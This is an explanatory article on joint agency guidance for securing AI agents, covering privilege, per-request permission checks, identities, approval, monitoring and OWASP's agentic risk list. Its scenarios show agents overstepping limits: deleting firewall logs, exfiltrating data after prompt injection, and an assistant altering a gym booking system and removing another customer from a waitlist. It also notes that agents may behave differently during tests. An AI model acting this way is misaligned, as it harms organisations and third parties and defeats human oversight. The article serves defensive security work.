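
| Category | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and gains the agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | An organisation sets the agent up insecurely | A customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
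| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly or someone exploits it | A patching agent deletes firewall logs |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep passing unclear tasks to each other, and one selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why the system acted | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each holds part of the record |

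These categories overlap. The agencies class the patching scenario as a behaviour risk, although the agent does what someone asks. It can delete the logs because the organisation gave it far more write access than patching requires, which is a privilege problem. An organisation that sees only a behaviour problem might rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the excess access in place.

### The patching agent

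In the opening example, an insider from outside the IT group asks an agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Firewall logs record network connections, so deleting them could hide an intrusion.

If the agent does both jobs through PowerShell, a rule that allows PowerShell permits both, and a rule that blocks it stops the patching too. Blocking every command that deletes files would also interfere with patching, because installing a patch often involves removing old files.

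The agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times that a job requires, and checking a caller's identity against approved groups. The table applies this advice to the insider's request, assuming that any employee is allowed to ask for a patch.

| Rule | Installing the patch | Deleting the firewall logs |
|---|---|---|
| Allow PowerShell | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block PowerShell | Refused | Refused |
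| Requester: only the IT group may have logs deleted | Allowed | Refused |
| Resource: the agent may write to program folders but not log folders | Allowed | Refused |
| Operation: the agent may add log entries but not delete any | Allowed | Refused |

The requester rule has to check the account that sent the request, because anyone can claim in a prompt to work in IT. The rule would still fail if the insider belonged to the IT group, or if a planted sentence misled the agent during a job for an IT administrator, since the request would appear to come from the administrator. The limits on resource and operation would hold in both cases because they don't depend on who made the request.

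Patch installers complicate this because they often run with administrator rights, so an installer that the agent starts might be able to change logs that the agent's own account can't. The organisation could instead let the agent ask a separate update service to install a named patch from an approved supplier. The agent would then need no write access to the devices. Central log storage, which CISA and its partners recommended in 2024, would preserve a copy of the entries.

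Ordinary patch-management software could probably do this job without an agent. It has no free-text prompt where an employee can add a second task.

### Checking permission at each use

The customer-support scenario shows the danger of checking permissions only once. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, and grants broad access at start-up without properly reviewing what the component needs. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on stored approvals. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should require a fresh check for every request, and move on to agents that handle billing and refunds.

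The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that verifies identity and permission for each request. Suppose an administrator withdraws a component's access while the agent is running because the component is behaving strangely. The component's next request fails if the system checks every request, but if it checks only at start-up, the component keeps its access until the next restart.

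Repeating the check doesn't help if the permission is too broad. The patching agent had permission to delete logs, so it would pass the check every time. The check also has to depend on something that can differ between requests, such as who asked or which task the agent is doing.

Every agent also depends on the central service, so if it goes down, agents must either stop or continue unchecked. The agencies favour fail-safe defaults, under which an agent stops and refers uncertain situations to a person. Stopping may be acceptable for an agent that prepares a weekly report but disruptive for one that answers customers all day.

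### Identities and short-lived credentials

When several agents share an account, investigators can't easily tell which one acted, and an administrator can't shut off one without affecting the others. The agencies therefore advise developers to give each agent its own identity, which the agent proves with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation keeps a registry of approved agents and their roles, refuses any agent or key that isn't in it, and periodically checks it against the agents that are running.

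A separate identity shows which agent acted but not who asked it to. In the purchasing scenario, the attacker works through a trusted agent, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice. A useful log would also record the requester and any chain of delegation between agents. The agencies recommend recording such chains and setting an expiry time for delegated authority.

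They also advise replacing long-lived passwords and tokens with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they recommend just-in-time access, in which the system issues credentials only when needed.

For example, the reporting agent might need only ten minutes to produce its weekly report, but a permanent token would work all week. If the token expired when the job ended, someone who copied it would have a few minutes at most to use it. The second wave of the Nx attack began more than a day after the maintainers' advisory, so tokens that lasted an hour would mostly have expired by then.

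Short-lived credentials do little against someone who misdirects the agent while it is working. The insider in the patching scenario didn't need to steal anything, because the agent used its own valid credentials for him.

### Approval before consequential actions

The agencies want a person to approve an action before the agent takes it if a mistake would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The patching agent could then install the patch immediately while its request to delete logs waited for review.

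The reviewer would need to know who made the request, since cleaning up logs can sound like routine maintenance. The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. A planted instruction that misleads an agent about an action could also mislead it about whether to ask for approval.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and they recommend adding a person when the stakes are high. But agents built on the same model may share weaknesses, so three approvals could provide little more protection than one.

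People who approve an agent's actions can also tire of reviewing them, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Requiring approval for every outgoing connection would probably overwhelm a coding agent's user within hours, unless the organisation approved the usual hosts in advance, as OpenAI does for its own staff.

### Monitoring and reversibility

The agencies advise organisations to monitor an agent's inputs and outputs, to record its tool calls, permission changes, memory use and reasoning, and to compare its own reports with independent system logs. For instance, the patching agent might report that it had completed maintenance, while a separate log showed that it had deleted thousands of firewall records. The agent shouldn't be able to write to that log.

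The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs can be large, repetitive and hard to interpret, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. They therefore recommend automated rules that raise an alert or pause the agent, as well as rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

Mistakes that monitoring catches too late do less harm if they can be reversed. An administrator can often uninstall a faulty patch, but she can recover deleted logs only if a copy exists. An organisation can make deletion safer by having the agent move files to a protected folder, where they stay for a month before another process erases them. Nobody can reliably recall confidential data after an agent has sent it, so sending it needs a limit or approval beforehand.

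The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to an incident that ABC News had reported in August 2026. An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

The directorate recommends that people review and approve agents' actions, especially those that may affect other users. The gym could have protected its customers more reliably by preventing one customer's account from changing another's place on the list. The directorate also advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users appropriately, since an agent may find weaknesses that its user never intended to exploit.

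### Incomplete allowlists

The agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated allowlist may give an agent access to resources, system calls or commands beyond its intended privilege. This is puzzling at first, because an allowlist normally blocks anything missing from it, so a missing entry should cause an unnecessary refusal rather than extra access.

The agencies don't explain how this happens, but a list entry can lack a condition. For example, a list may allow the reporting agent to use Python without restricting the folders it can read. A list can also miss a route to a resource, as when a harness checks shell commands against its list but an MCP server performs the same operation without that check.

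An outdated allowlist can grant too much. It may still contain permissions from a finished project, or an update may give a tool new functions under the same name. The agencies recommend approving specific versions of tools and regularly verifying that they are secure. This would catch the changed tool, but the patching agent could have deleted the logs even if the allowlist had been up to date.

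### OWASP's entry on tool misuse

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed. The expert reviewers included a NIST representative. Several companies that praised the list in OWASP's announcement sell security products for agents, so they benefit when organisations take these risks seriously.

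One of the ten entries, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Sotiropoulos (2026), who helped lead the work on the list, explains in *Agentic Security* that a harmful sequence of steps can remain "in policy" because the agent has permission for each one.

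In one example, an agent has a tool that accepts requests to clean up old items and provide a summary. An attacker supplies text that leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses a permitted email or web tool to send the summary and affected data outside the organisation.

This is harder to prevent than the deletion of firewall logs, because deleting records is part of the agent's job. The requester, the database and the operation could all be acceptable. The operator would need a definition of "old" that the tool itself can enforce, such as "unchanged for seven years". A fixed list of recipients could stop the leak, and a holding folder could make the deletion reversible.

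OWASP lists tool misuse, identity abuse and unexpected code execution separately, so misuse of an interpreter could fall under any of the three. Sotiropoulos illustrates identity abuse with a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. The assistant leaks the token to a less privileged agent when it hands over a task, and an attacker then asks that agent to make a private repository public. A credential that worked only for the original task would have prevented this.

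Sotiropoulos recommends narrow tool permissions, sandboxing, tokens tied to a workflow, and approval for each action. The agencies recommend approval only for consequential actions, but their advice otherwise overlaps heavily with his, and they suggest using OWASP's material to identify threats. The operator still has to decide how narrow each permission should be and which sequences of permitted actions would be harmful.

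### NIST's planned overlays

NIST is developing control overlays for AI systems, drawing on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls, with supplementary guidance, adapted from a more general baseline.

In August 2026, NIST still listed single agents and systems of several agents as proposed use cases for its overlays. Finished overlays could be more precise than the joint guidance, because an organisation could check its agents against specific controls from a catalogue it may already use. But the operator would still have to decide which folders an agent needs and which records are critical, because NIST can't know this for each company.

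### Cost and vagueness

An organisation might reasonably object that the joint guidance asks for too much. The agencies list more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them by cost or importance. A large bank may already have central access control, certificates and round-the-clock monitoring, but a small company that wants an agent to sort invoices probably has none of these, and adding them could cost more than the agent saves.

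The agencies don't answer this objection directly, but they give reasons for their approach. They regard agents as IT systems that belong within an organisation's existing security framework, so the organisation can extend controls it already has. They also argue that until standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the small company, this may mean giving the agent access only to a folder of copied invoices, or not using an agent.

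The guidance is also vague about how long its main restriction should last. In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, but in the conclusion they say organisations should begin with such tasks. The agencies' advice to increase access and autonomy in phases suggests that the restriction applies only at first.

The joint guidance recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role. But it also warns that agents may behave differently during tests, and that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If so, a good test result is weak grounds for giving an agent more authority. An organisation would have a better reason to do so if the new permissions could cause only limited, reversible harm even when the agent misbehaved.

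Some of the vagueness is understandable, because the agencies are writing for many industries while the technology is still changing. Sotiropoulos describes models of agent identity and trust as "emerging but immature". A government requirement to use one identity system might commit organisations to a product that others soon abandon.

The agencies offer scenarios but don't measure how much each control reduces harm. Security teams have used some of the recommended controls, such as restricted permissions and protected logs, for decades, while reputation scores for agents and approval by groups of agents are much newer. An organisation with a small budget would do better to start with the established controls, which would have prevented the patching agent from deleting the logs no matter who asked.
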